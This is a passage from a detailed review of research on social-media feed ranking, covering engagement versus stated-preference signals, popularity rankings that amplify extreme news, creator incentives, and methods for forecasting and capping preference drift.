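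Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, using the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. Its tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed. But the reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets from the other political side. The feed also contained less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement-based one.

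Ranking tweets by people's considered answers can also favour a one-sided feed. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by ranking hostile ones lower. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. However, the pool of tweets was very small and engagement ranking had chosen about half of it, so it may have held few polite tweets from the other side for readers who would welcome them.

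How well engagement reflects users' values also depends on the type of engagement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the survey of 715 X users described earlier. On average, users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed by accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the For You feed amplified. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans.

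If people often reply to object, a feed that weights replies heavily would show them more posts they object to. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the researchers could analyse only 961 reactions from 149 people, and about 65 of those reactions were replies.

### What platforms optimise now

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can refer to several different decisions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with experts from industry and academia, distinguishes four levels of objective. A company may aim for more daily users, judge teams by comparing users who have their new features with a group who don't over six to twelve months, approve individual changes after one or two weeks of testing, and rank each post by predicted clicks. The ranking formula can therefore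 favour clicks even if executives would accept fewer clicks to keep users.

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released new code for its For You feed in January 2026 and promised updates every four weeks. According to xAI's *x algorithm*, which describes an early 2026 release, the model that predicts reactions is now based on Grok, the company's language model. The engineers removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics. This probably makes it more important to choose the right reactions and weights, since fewer other rules remain to correct a poor choice.

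Since 2023, X has changed which user reactions it predicts when scoring posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* praised the 2023 formula for apparently not predicting whether users would pause on a post while scrolling, and warned that this kind of signal amplifies trashy content that people can't help looking at. The 2026 code does predict lingering, so the score may now depend more on how hard a post is to ignore.

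Facebook combines engagement with surveys. Meta's *Ranking and content* lists predictions of whether a user will comment on a post, whether the post will start a conversation, and whether the user would call it "worth your time". In January 2026, Meta described a newer model for Reels, Facebook's short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) explains that the model learns from randomly placed surveys that ask how well a video matches the user's interests. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that Instagram's models and signals change frequently, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

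Facebook's focus on conversation goes back to its "Meaningful Social Interactions" (MSI) change of January 2018, which gave more weight to comments and shares, especially among friends and family. Facebook reasoned that people get more from active exchanges than from passive viewing. But arguments also produce comments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

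MSI could also change a lot without a similar change in overall use. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes a 2018 test in which Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed. MSI fell by about 20%. Time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still declining.

### The case for engagement

People generally use engagement-ranked feeds more and keep coming back to them. When Facebook and Instagram gave users mostly chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts per day. Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking typically increases the number of daily users by 1% to 9% in such experiments.

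These comparisons test whole ranking systems, which also include quality filters and other signals. Even so, returning to a platform is usually a more deliberate choice than watching one more video. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 makes that choice, so retention shows that users expect some benefit, but not how much. The feeds with a welfare of 1 and 7 both retain their users.

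Engagement data is plentiful, and some of it reflects fairly deliberate choices. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) places signals on a scale from impulsive to deliberative. Workshop participants said that actions that take more effort or intent, such as writing a longer comment, bookmarking a post or following its author, tend to be better signs that a user will stay. In 2012 YouTube began optimising for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention eventually rose.

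In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the usual rankings included quality signals. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between current default feeds and chronological ones a false one, because designers have many other options.

### How well quality signals and surveys work

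A quality signal is a score that doesn't depend on the viewer, such as a prediction that a headline is misleading. Platforms can easily undervalue these signals if they test them too briefly, as in a two-week launch test. Facebook removed several from the ranking for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

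Quality and sensitivity are different, however. Cunningham writes that reducing nudity, abuse or highly partisan posts often hurts retention, and that surveyed users have sometimes been fairly positive about such content. He also says that platforms often choose survey questions whose answers match their own measures of quality and sensitivity. A survey chosen this way is not an independent check on those measures.

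Some platforms already use surveys, though usually alongside engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they used models that predict survey answers, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes surveys as far from pervasive in recommendation. One difficulty is that survey answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

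In the selection example, if survey answers measured value perfectly, ranking by predictions that have a correlation of 0.2 with those answers would give the top 1% a mean value of 0.53. This is lower than the 0.84 from ranking by engagement when value and pull are independent, but much higher than the −0.50 from ranking by engagement when their correlation is −0.5. In the independent case, the best combination of the two signals gives 0.97, provided that errors in the survey predictions are unrelated to pull.

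The wording of a survey question matters too. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, compared three questions as predictors of whether a user would return the next day. Without a survey, the model was right 78.0% of the time. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time left accuracy at 78.0%, and asking whether it matched their interests raised it to 78.2%. Asking how likely they were to return for similar posts raised it to 83.0%.

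When the researchers used predicted answers to the last question in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reports of bad content fell by 1.4%. The question may just be a better proxy for retention, because people can intend to return to something they would rather give up. Its success doesn't show that the other questions are useless for ranking. Meta reported better retention from the Reels model, which is based on a question about interests, and a signal can improve a feed without predicting whether a particular person will return the next day.

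### Testing a proxy against a better measure

The first step is to sample items from the full pool of candidates, including those the system would not normally show. In the selection example, value and pull are independent across the pool, but their correlation among the top 1% of items is about −0.66, because an item with little value needs a lot of pull to get in. A platform that studied only the items it showed could wrongly conclude that content with high pull generally has low value. Cunningham makes a similar point about some of Facebook's internal findings on engagement and quality.

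The platform should then ask randomly chosen users to rate items from this sample and the items that the proxy ranks highest. It should include people who would normally scroll past, because those who engage are not a representative sample. The main comparison is between the average stated value of the proxy's top choices and that of the randomly drawn items, with separate results for politics, health and other sensitive categories. To reliably detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, a platform needs about 63 independent ratings in each group. To detect a difference of 0.18, like the one Milli and colleagues found for political tweets, it needs about 480 in each group.

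Satisfaction after a session is harder to interpret. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in their model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p and eventually falls if q is less than p. For the moreish feed in the table, where q is 0.9 and p is 0.8, average satisfaction is lowest after sessions of nine items, then rises. The longest sessions are the most satisfying, even though moreishness has cut average welfare from 5 to 1. To avoid mistaking this pattern for evidence that the feed serves users well, a platform could randomly assign users to feeds with different weights and compare their average satisfaction. It could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they did.

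These groups should run for months, given what happened with quality signals at Facebook and YouTube. The platform should also track outcomes that neither the proxy nor the survey measures, such as hostility toward the other political side. Milli and colleagues found that hostility only because they measured it separately from what users said they wanted.

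## How other users and creators push shared rankings toward extremes

Most feeds rank posts partly by how other people reacted to them. If people with extreme views like and share more than the rest, the posts they favour can rise in other people's feeds even if nobody's taste has changed. The supply of posts can also change if creators learn which ones rise and make more like them.

### A news list ranked by popularity

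D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied unequal activity with a list of ten news articles about the same event. Two articles came from each of five political stances: extreme left, moderate left, centre, moderate right and extreme right. Readers arrive one at a time, click on one article, and then choose whether to like or share it. In the model, the probability that a reader clicks on an article is proportional to

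β^(10 − rank) × C

Here C is how much readers of that stance favour the article's stance, and β is the position bias, the advantage of being ranked one place higher. C is fixed, so readers' tastes can't drift in this model.

To estimate these numbers, the researchers showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. They estimated a position bias of 1.09, which makes the top article 1.09⁹, or about 2.2, times as likely to get a click as an equally appealing article at the bottom. If a reader finds a moderate article and an extreme one equally appealing, the extreme one gets 32% of the reader's clicks on the pair when it is at the bottom and the moderate one is at the top, and 68% when they swap places.

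Participants preferred articles that matched their own stance. Those on the extreme left liked or shared about 50% of the articles they opened, and those on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

A click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, or 1 + η points if the reader also likes or shares it. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers form three groups, each with its own ranking. A click counts in full in the ranking for the reader's group, but its points are multiplied by 1 − λ in the other two, where λ is the personalization parameter. If λ is 0, everyone sees the same list, and if it is 1, each group's list depends only on that group's clicks.

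The engagement-reward parameter η gives more influence over the ranking to users who like or share more often. With η = 0, every click is worth 1 point. With η = 100, a click from someone who likes or shares half the time is worth 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points on average, and a click from someone who does so 35% of the time is worth 36. Most of this advantage is already present at much lower rewards, since the ratio between the two is 1.33 at η = 10 and 1.42 at η = 100.

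The list sorts articles by total points, so even a small lead can put an article on top. More readers then click on it, including readers with milder views, and some of them like or share it too.

### What happened when real readers updated the list

D'Ignazi and colleagues then let 1,534 new participants interact with lists that changed after every click. They compared a neutral ranking (λ = 0, η = 0) with one that combined full personalization and a strong reward (λ = 1, η = 100). They ran each ranking three separate times per topic, for a total of 24 runs of about 253 clicks each. They measured the last 200 clicks in each run, after the effect of the random starting order had mostly worn off.

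Left- and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more under the personalized ranking that rewarded engagement. Their clicks on centrist news fell by roughly 15% to 20%, while centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. The difference came from the article order that earlier readers had produced, not from repeated exposure changing people's tastes, because each person clicked only once per topic.

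The table shows the average position of each type of article, where 1 is the top of the list.

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, same for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalized, left-leaning readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalized, centrist readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
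| Personalized, right-leaning readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Extreme-right articles rose to the top of the right-leaning list, but moderate articles stayed ahead of extreme ones on the left-leaning list. With a position bias of 1.09, rising from position 6.0 to 4.1 makes an extreme-left article about 18% more likely to get a click than an equally appealing article that doesn't move. Rising from 7.7 to 3.2 makes an extreme-right article about 47% more likely to get one. Position alone could therefore account for the extra clicks.

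The average distance of clicked articles from the centre rose on all four topics, but the increase was not significant for climate change. The gap between what left- and right-leaning readers clicked on grew for every topic except gender policies. The significance tests need some caution because clicks in the same run depend on one another. The pattern held when the researchers grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. But if we treat each run as one observation, each topic has only three runs per condition, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.05 even if every run in one condition scored higher than every run in the other.

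The model predicted the results fairly well. Across the eight combinations of topic and ranking, simulated and observed values had a correlation of 0.88 for both measures. The correlation for the detailed click shares was 0.97, but much of that probably reflects people's preference for articles from their own side, which the researchers had already measured and put into the simulation.

The experiment changed λ and η together, so it can't show how much each contributed. D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them separately only in simulation, where increasing either one made reading more extreme and more polarized. On every topic, personalization alone produced a wider gap between left and right than the reward alone did. It also made reading more extreme than the reward did on immigration and climate change, and about equally extreme on the other two topics. One likely reason is that likes from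 the left and the right partly cancel out in a shared list.

Participants also had to choose one political article from each list, whereas people on a real feed can scroll past all of them. On the other hand, real feeds often display popularity as well as ranking by it, and the experiment did not display it. In a follow-up, *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026), 204 participants saw lists with randomly assigned positions and like counts. The top article got 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%, while the article with the most likes got 21% and the one with the fewest got 7.2%. In the fitted model these advantages multiply, so a popular article can benefit from both its position and its like count. But the researchers exaggerated the differences between like counts to make them easier to notice, so the effect may be smaller on a real feed.

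### When rewarding engagement favours the centre

The experiment builds on a theory from Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio's *Ranking for engagement* (2026). They prove that a larger reward for likes and shares increases both total engagement and polarization, which they measure as the gap between what the two sides read. In their simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased polarization from 1.8 to 2.8.

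This result depends on extreme users being more active. When Germano and colleagues made everyone equally active, the same increase in η reduced polarization from 1.8 to 1.3. People in the model like or share only articles close to their own view, and most people are near the centre. When everyone is equally active, central articles therefore get the most likes, and rewarding likes moves them up the ranking.

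Whether a ranking favours extreme articles depends on both how many people hold each view and how often they react. Suppose everyone clicks only on articles that match their own stance. With η = 100 and activity rates of 50% for extreme users and 35% for moderates, moderate articles get more points if moderates outnumber extreme users by more than 51 to 36, or about 1.42 to 1. Participants in the experiments by D'Ignazi and colleagues leaned toward strong positions on these topics, although many described themselves as moderate in general. The same ranking might favour moderate articles in a population with more moderates.

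The theory also assumes a much larger difference in activity than the experiment found. In its simplest version, someone exactly at the centre never likes or shares anything, while someone two standard deviations away is active 86% of the time. In the experiment, rates ranged from 30% to 50%, which was still enough of a difference for η to increase extremity in simulations based on them.

Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million American Facebook users in which people with extreme views accounted for much of the political and other hard news that users shared, but not of the sport, entertainment or travel content. Ranking items higher when they are shared could therefore push political news toward extremes without doing the same to sport.

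*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* describes a simulation in which viral posts made opinions less polarized. These posts were almost always neutral or close to it, because more users were near the neutral position than near either extreme. The model has no group of extreme users who react more than others, so its result doesn't contradict the experiment.

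### What creators gain from tricks and quality

So far the articles have been fixed, but on a real platform creators can respond to the ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete to have their work recommended. Each creator chooses how much to invest in quality, which users like, and how much to rely on tricks, which increase engagement but make the content worse for users. A trick might be a misleading headline, or offensive language that gets people to repost a message with an angry comment. Users skip anything that would leave them worse off than not watching.

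Suppose a video's benefit to a viewer is 1 + quality − tricks, its engagement is quality + tricks, and tricks take the creator almost no effort. If the platform ranks by engagement, a creator with a video of quality 2 can add 3 units of tricks before viewers start to skip it. This brings engagement to 5 and the viewer's benefit to zero. To add more tricks without losing viewers, the creator must first raise the video's quality.

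Posts that use more tricks therefore tend to be higher in quality too, and Immorlica and colleagues found this positive correlation in Twitter data. This makes the harm harder to spot, because the most manipulative posts may also be among the best made.

If the platform instead recommends videos at random, creators in this example gain nothing from either quality or tricks, so they make plain videos, each with a benefit of 1. Viewers do better than under engagement ranking. Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations can also be better for viewers in more general cases. They also show that once creators have adapted, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. The comparison with quality ranking is idealised because a real platform can't observe quality directly.

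Making tricks harder to use doesn't always help. Creators need both tricks and quality to compete, so if tricks take more effort, competing takes more effort overall, and creators may invest less in quality. In some cases, the average quality of what users watch falls.

How quickly the platform learns also affects creators' incentives. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, study creators who post repeatedly and value later income less. Standard learning algorithms give each new observation less weight as data accumulates, so a good post today hardly affects future recommendations.

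Suppose a recommendation is worth 1 to a creator, the cost of effort is the square of its level, and the creator values income one step later at 90% of the same income now. With a common learning schedule, the bound Hu and colleagues proved limits effort to about 0.09 after 10,000 steps and 0.009 after a million. An algorithm that penalises creators for low-quality posts can stop this decline. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a similar problem on platforms that rank purely by relevance to the viewer. Creators there have no reason to make an effort, and a minimum standard only partly solves this because less able creators drop out.

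However, a creator who makes no effort might post dull copies of other people's videos, which are low in quality but not extreme. These models show that ranking can change what creators make, but whether the result is more extreme depends on whether creators can get engagement from extreme material with little effort.

### Creators who follow their audience

Creators can also change their subject or political position to suit their viewers. In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) apply the biased-assimilation rule of Hązła and colleagues to both users and creators, so creators in their model also move toward viewers who like their work and away from those who dislike it.

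Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has some minimum chance of reaching every user, and neither side changes too fast, everyone eventually gathers around one position or two opposite ones. The little random content that some platforms show to increase variety is enough to meet the first condition. If the platform instead shows each user only the k creators who match them best, more groups can survive. With 100 creators and k = 10, ten separate groups can last indefinitely.

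The theorem doesn't show how long this takes. Its proof relies on a particular run of recommendations that will happen sooner or later, as with weak degeneracy. With 100 users and a minimum chance of 1%, the proof guarantees only a 10⁻²⁰⁰ probability for each step of that run. The researchers' simulations also polarized, so the process can be much faster than the proof suggests. Users' tastes also change in this model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of creators.

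### Evidence that feeds select what gets made

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from engagement ranking what kind of post spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. If so, field experiments that find little change in readers' attitudes over a few months could miss an important harm. When a platform gives a small random group a different ranking, that group still chooses from posts that creators made for the usual one. The experiment can measure the effect of reordering those posts, but not what creators would have made if the ranking had changed for everyone.

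This argument about experimental design is strong, but there is less direct evidence on creators. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, counted recommended videos by public figures and other creators. Far-left creators received 444,116 recommendations and far-right creators received 150,927. Centrist, moderate-left and moderate-right creators together received 1,415, or about 0.2% of the total.

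These figures show how lopsided a set of recommendations can be, but not why. Far-left creators may have posted more, attracted more viewers, or benefited more from the ranking. Recommendations also tended to match the political side of the videos a user had already watched. To show that the ranking changed what creators post, researchers would need to compare the same creators' posts before and after a ranking change, preferably alongside those of creators whose reach did not change.

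### What simulated networks depend on

Simulations can include the whole population, but their results depend heavily on how the simulated users respond to posts. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users with opinions from −1 to 1. Each user's opinion moves toward the average of the posts within 0.45 of it, and the user ignores the rest. Users can also unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post.

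When the recommender chose posts with opinions similar to the user's, users tended to separate into like-minded networks before their opinions moved apart. When it chose posts by people who shared contacts with the user, opinions typically moved apart first. Matching by opinion delayed polarization but eventually made it stronger, so a short test could favour the wrong algorithm. Reposting spread messages beyond an author's followers but also turned small differences of opinion into larger divisions.

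Polarization in this model means that opinions form separate clusters. Since users only average the opinions they accept, nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme post they have seen. If users could also react against opposing posts, as in some of the models of changing taste, opinions could move beyond that limit.

In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, the language-model users moved further toward their own side after 27% to 40% of opposing messages, depending on the language model. Even a more moderate message from their own side made them more extreme in about a fifth of cases. These tendencies can produce extreme opinions without a recommender. In the main simulation, the average distance from neutral reached 0.80 out of a possible 1 with no recommendations. People may respond differently from these simulated users.

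Recommendations raised this figure to between 0.90 and 0.92. After equal numbers of posts, it was only 0.85 to 0.87, so extra exposure seems to explain about a third to a half of the increase. The rest could come from who saw which posts, but its size is uncertain because each condition had ten runs. In some cases, very large numbers of recommendations led to less polarization than moderate numbers did, possibly because they brought together users who disagreed.

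Tone affected the results too. Adding a dismissive sentence to a post about remote work, without changing the position it took, cut the average movement toward the author from 0.23 to 0.06 among users who disagreed. A simulation that represents each post only by its position on a scale would treat the two versions as identical.

### Telling these effects apart from changing tastes

If users click on more extreme posts than they did a year ago, a platform can run three checks. It can offer users posts saved from last year, in random order and without like counts. It can randomly sample new posts before ranking them. It can also recalculate popularity so that every user has the same total influence, however often they click, like or share. The table shows the results to expect from each cause acting alone.

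| Check | Active users dominate the ranking | Creators make more extreme posts | Users' tastes have become more extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from the saved posts | Same as last year | Same as last year | More extreme |
| Random sample of new posts | Same as last year | More extreme | Same as last year |
| Ranking with equal influence | Less extreme | Little change | Little change |

As a baseline, the platform needs last year's choices from the saved posts, collected in the same way. Ideally the same people would take part both times, because a change in who uses the platform can look like a change in taste.

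Recalculating the ranking from old data with equal weight for each user will probably understate the influence of active users. Other people clicked on posts partly because active users had already pushed them up, and reweighting doesn't remove those clicks. A live test avoids this problem by starting several lists from random orders, as D'Ignazi and colleagues did, and giving each user equal influence on some of the lists. In their simulations, lists settled after 200 to 300 clicks, so the test could be quick on a busy platform.

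Comparing topics can also help test whether unequal activity causes the drift. If it does, drift should be strongest where people with extreme views react much more than others, and weak or absent where everyone reacts at similar rates. If political news and sport differ in this way but drift similarly, that would point to another cause.

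## Forecasting and limiting drift before an algorithm is launched

The tests described so far need people who have already used the feed, so a platform may discover drift only after causing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting drift from data that platforms already hold.

### From old logs to a forecast

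The platform starts with logs from past policies, which record each list of items a user saw and the item they chose. These logs contain choices but not preferences, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. Carroll and colleagues assume that, for a list in which every item appears once,

probability of choosing an item ∝ e^(β × its value to the user)

A higher β means that people choose their favourites more consistently.

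A neural network then estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The rule converts this estimate into a probability for each item in the next list, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The network thus learns how preferences tend to change after different histories, which Jiang and colleagues had to assume.

To test a new policy, the platform lets it pick a list for a simulated user, draws the user's choice from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. Many such runs predict how the user's preferences will change over time. Older policies may already have changed users' preferences, so a variant of the method estimates each user's earliest preferences from their later behaviour and starts the simulation from those.

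The last step compares the predicted path with "safe shifts", meaning changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. Carroll and colleagues suggest two. In the simpler one, the user keeps their initial preferences. The other, natural preference shifts, is how a user's preferences would change if the system showed random items. It is a proxy for how tastes would develop if a person could look through everything and choose freely, which nobody can observe.

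The distance between the new policy's path and a safe one is

D = Σ expected (value of the chosen item now − value of the same item under the safe preferences)

with the sum running over all time steps. Suppose a user of the new feed picks a true-crime video at each of ten steps and values each one at 0.9, but would have valued them at 0.2 under the safe preferences. Then D is 7. If the same user has lost all interest in cookery but never picks a cookery video, D stays at 7. It therefore misses changes in taste for items the user no longer chooses. D can even be negative, if the chosen items would have suited the safe preferences better than the actual ones.

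### What the simulated policies did

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Preferences were represented as directions on a circle, and all users started near 130°. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a system could get more engagement by moving them there. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a system trained with reinforcement learning would shift users' preferences to increase engagement.

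The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured by three sets of preferences. The penalised policies were rewarded equally for all three values, while the other policies were rewarded only for the first.

| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
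| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary RL drove most users' preferences into one small region, and the myopic policy did the same less strongly. By the sum of the three values, ordinary RL was 35% worse than the myopic policy, which was 40% worse than penalised RL. These percentages don't measure drift directly, and penalised RL had an advantage because it was trained on that sum. Subtracting the natural-preference column from the first column gives D, which is 8.58 for ordinary RL, 3.70 for the myopic policy and 0.71 for penalised RL.

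Penalised RL scored 30% lower on current preferences than ordinary RL and about 8% lower than the myopic policy, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight. A platform that already uses a myopic ranker would probably care more about the 8% figure.

All of these results used the simulated users' true rules. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, each penalised policy still scored well above its unpenalised counterpart, but the estimates of drift were badly wrong. For ordinary RL, the estimated distance from natural preferences was 3.53, while the true distance was 8.58. A platform that set a limit of 5, for example, and relied on this estimate would have approved the policy. The estimate may have been too low because RL moved users toward preferences that were rare in the logs.

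### Why a forecast can be wrong

The rest of the method depends on the assumed choice rule. If a user picks true crime over cookery 73% of the time, the same clicks fit a β of 1, where the user values true crime more by 1 unit, and a β of 4, where the difference is only a quarter of a unit. When Carroll and colleagues used a wrong choice rule, the network's predictions remained fairly good. The wrong rule also predicted choices less well, which suggests that a platform could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. But this comparison can't separate rules that predict the same choices, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can lead to identical behaviour.

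Logs from too few policies cause a different problem. If the old system showed cookery fans almost nothing but cookery, its logs can't be used to predict how a hundred true-crime videos would affect those fans, however many users the logs cover. Carroll and colleagues trained their network on a mixture of policies and expect real platforms to have similarly varied data. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests an easy way to get more out of ordinary logs. The platform records an item that it could have shown but didn't, along with the relative probability of showing each of the two. The choice between them is random, so the logs contain many small experiments. These experiments still can't be used to estimate the effects of items the old system would never have shown.

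The baselines can also count ordinary learning as harm. Someone who takes up chess and comes to enjoy advanced games through well-chosen lessons has moved away from both their initial preferences and the preferences a random feed would have given them. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat a large distance as a reason to investigate. The baselines can miss harm too. If creators have filled the platform with partisan posts, a random feed is partisan, and drifting toward it counts as natural.

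### Attempts with real data

Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole method on real users, though several studies cover parts of it. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracked changes in taste in real data on readers and books, including one reader's sharp loss of interest in children's books. But *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that this work mainly concerns causes outside the recommender, so it doesn't show how much the recommender contributed.

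*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) is the closest large-scale study to Carroll and colleagues' work. It fits a model to 35 days of viewing by about two million American Netflix users. Like Carroll and colleagues' network, the model uses each person's viewing history to estimate their current preferences. It then raises the predicted chance that they will watch a title if the homepage recommends it. Netflix randomises some recommendations, which allows the model to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's taste. The model predicts that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it used an older personalised algorithm.

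Unusually, the researchers checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix made some categories more prominent and others less so, in eight groups of about a million users each. When a title became less prominent, viewers moved to other titles or stopped watching, and the model's predictions of where they went had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is good evidence that a model fitted to logs can forecast what people will watch after a modest change. However, the changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the forecast for a fully random homepage. It also didn't measure whether anyone's tastes had changed.

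### Capping exposure

The simplest way for a platform to limit drift is to show people less of the material it is worried about, which doesn't require a precise forecast. Kalimeris and colleagues tried this on Facebook's video recommender. A classifier estimated the probability that each video contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. If such videos made up more than 25% of what a user saw over a week, the system multiplied their scores by 0.1 in that user's later sessions. A score of 0.8 would drop to 0.08, but the video could still appear when little else suited the user.

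The experiment ran for three weeks with 37,000 users each in the treatment and control groups. Compared with the control group, the treatment group saw fewer and fewer borderline videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, though Kalimeris and colleagues give no margin of error for that figure. Reducing exposure evidently doesn't have to reduce engagement, but three weeks may be too short to reveal the loss of retention that Cunningham says often follows when platforms reduce nudity. The widening gap in exposure between the groups fits a feedback loop running in reverse, but the experiment didn't test whether users' tastes had changed.

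Capping a user's exposure to problematic items may work better than deleting the items. In a simulation by the same researchers, problematic items made up 1% of the catalogue, and the simulated users were inclined to like them. With that share cut to 0.1%, the system still showed them increasingly often, because ordinary items with similar features led it to the ones that remained.

How well a cap on a category's share of the feed limits drift depends on how tastes respond to exposure. If people's tastes move toward the average of what they see, as in Curmei and colleagues' model of mere exposure, a feed with at most 25% horror can't pull anyone's taste for horror above that level. If interest keeps growing with every exposure, the cap only slows the growth. In either case, a cap covers only categories that someone has defined.

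### Adding diversity

A platform can also add variety without deciding which items are harmful. In the simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues, each of 100 users has an opinion between 0 and 1. As in the mere-exposure model, that opinion moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each item the user sees. The system normally shows an item at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and an item at 0 to everyone else, but with probability ε it picks an item at random. In 200 trials of 30 steps each, increasing ε reduced both polarization and engagement.

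With a little randomness in the feed, most users still become much more extreme. If ε is 0.2, the items shown to a user above 0.5 have an average position of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so in the long run the user's opinion hovers around 0.9. Users below 0.5 end up around 0.1, though everyone started between 0.3 and 0.7. By the same calculation, keeping the average at 0.7 would require ε to be 0.6, which means choosing most of the feed at random.

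The simulated drop in engagement is also hard to interpret. De Pasquale and colleagues measure engagement as the user's opinion times the item's position, so a user at 0 who sees an item at 0, a perfect match, counts as not engaged at all. They acknowledge that people sometimes engage with posts that offend them, which a measure based on agreement leaves out.

Their preferred alternative is to give each viewpoint a minimum amount of exposure, with higher positions in the feed counting for more, and then choose the most relevant items that meet those minimums. A conservative reader who follows economics might get a left-leaning article about inflation instead of a random left-leaning post. If the relevance scores are accurate, this can't do worse than random selection with the same exposure. The method requires the platform to label viewpoints, and the labels may be wrong. Variety can also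 backfire if the added items are too far from a user's taste, as Dean and Morgenstern found in their model.

Variety for each user can also conflict with variety across the platform. In the model by Lin and colleagues, narrow feeds kept more groups of creators distinct but showed each user less variety.

### Penalising predicted harm

Adding a penalty to the ranking objective seems more precise than either method, but it can have no effect at all. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a platform that never recommends harmful items, though users who ignore its recommendations may find some elsewhere. The platform maximises

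p − λ(1 − p)h

where p is the probability that the user accepts a recommendation, h is the probability that an item they find for themselves is harmful, and λ is the size of the penalty. If tastes are fixed, h is too, and a higher p always improves the score. The best feed is then the one that gets the most clicks, whether λ is 0 or a million.

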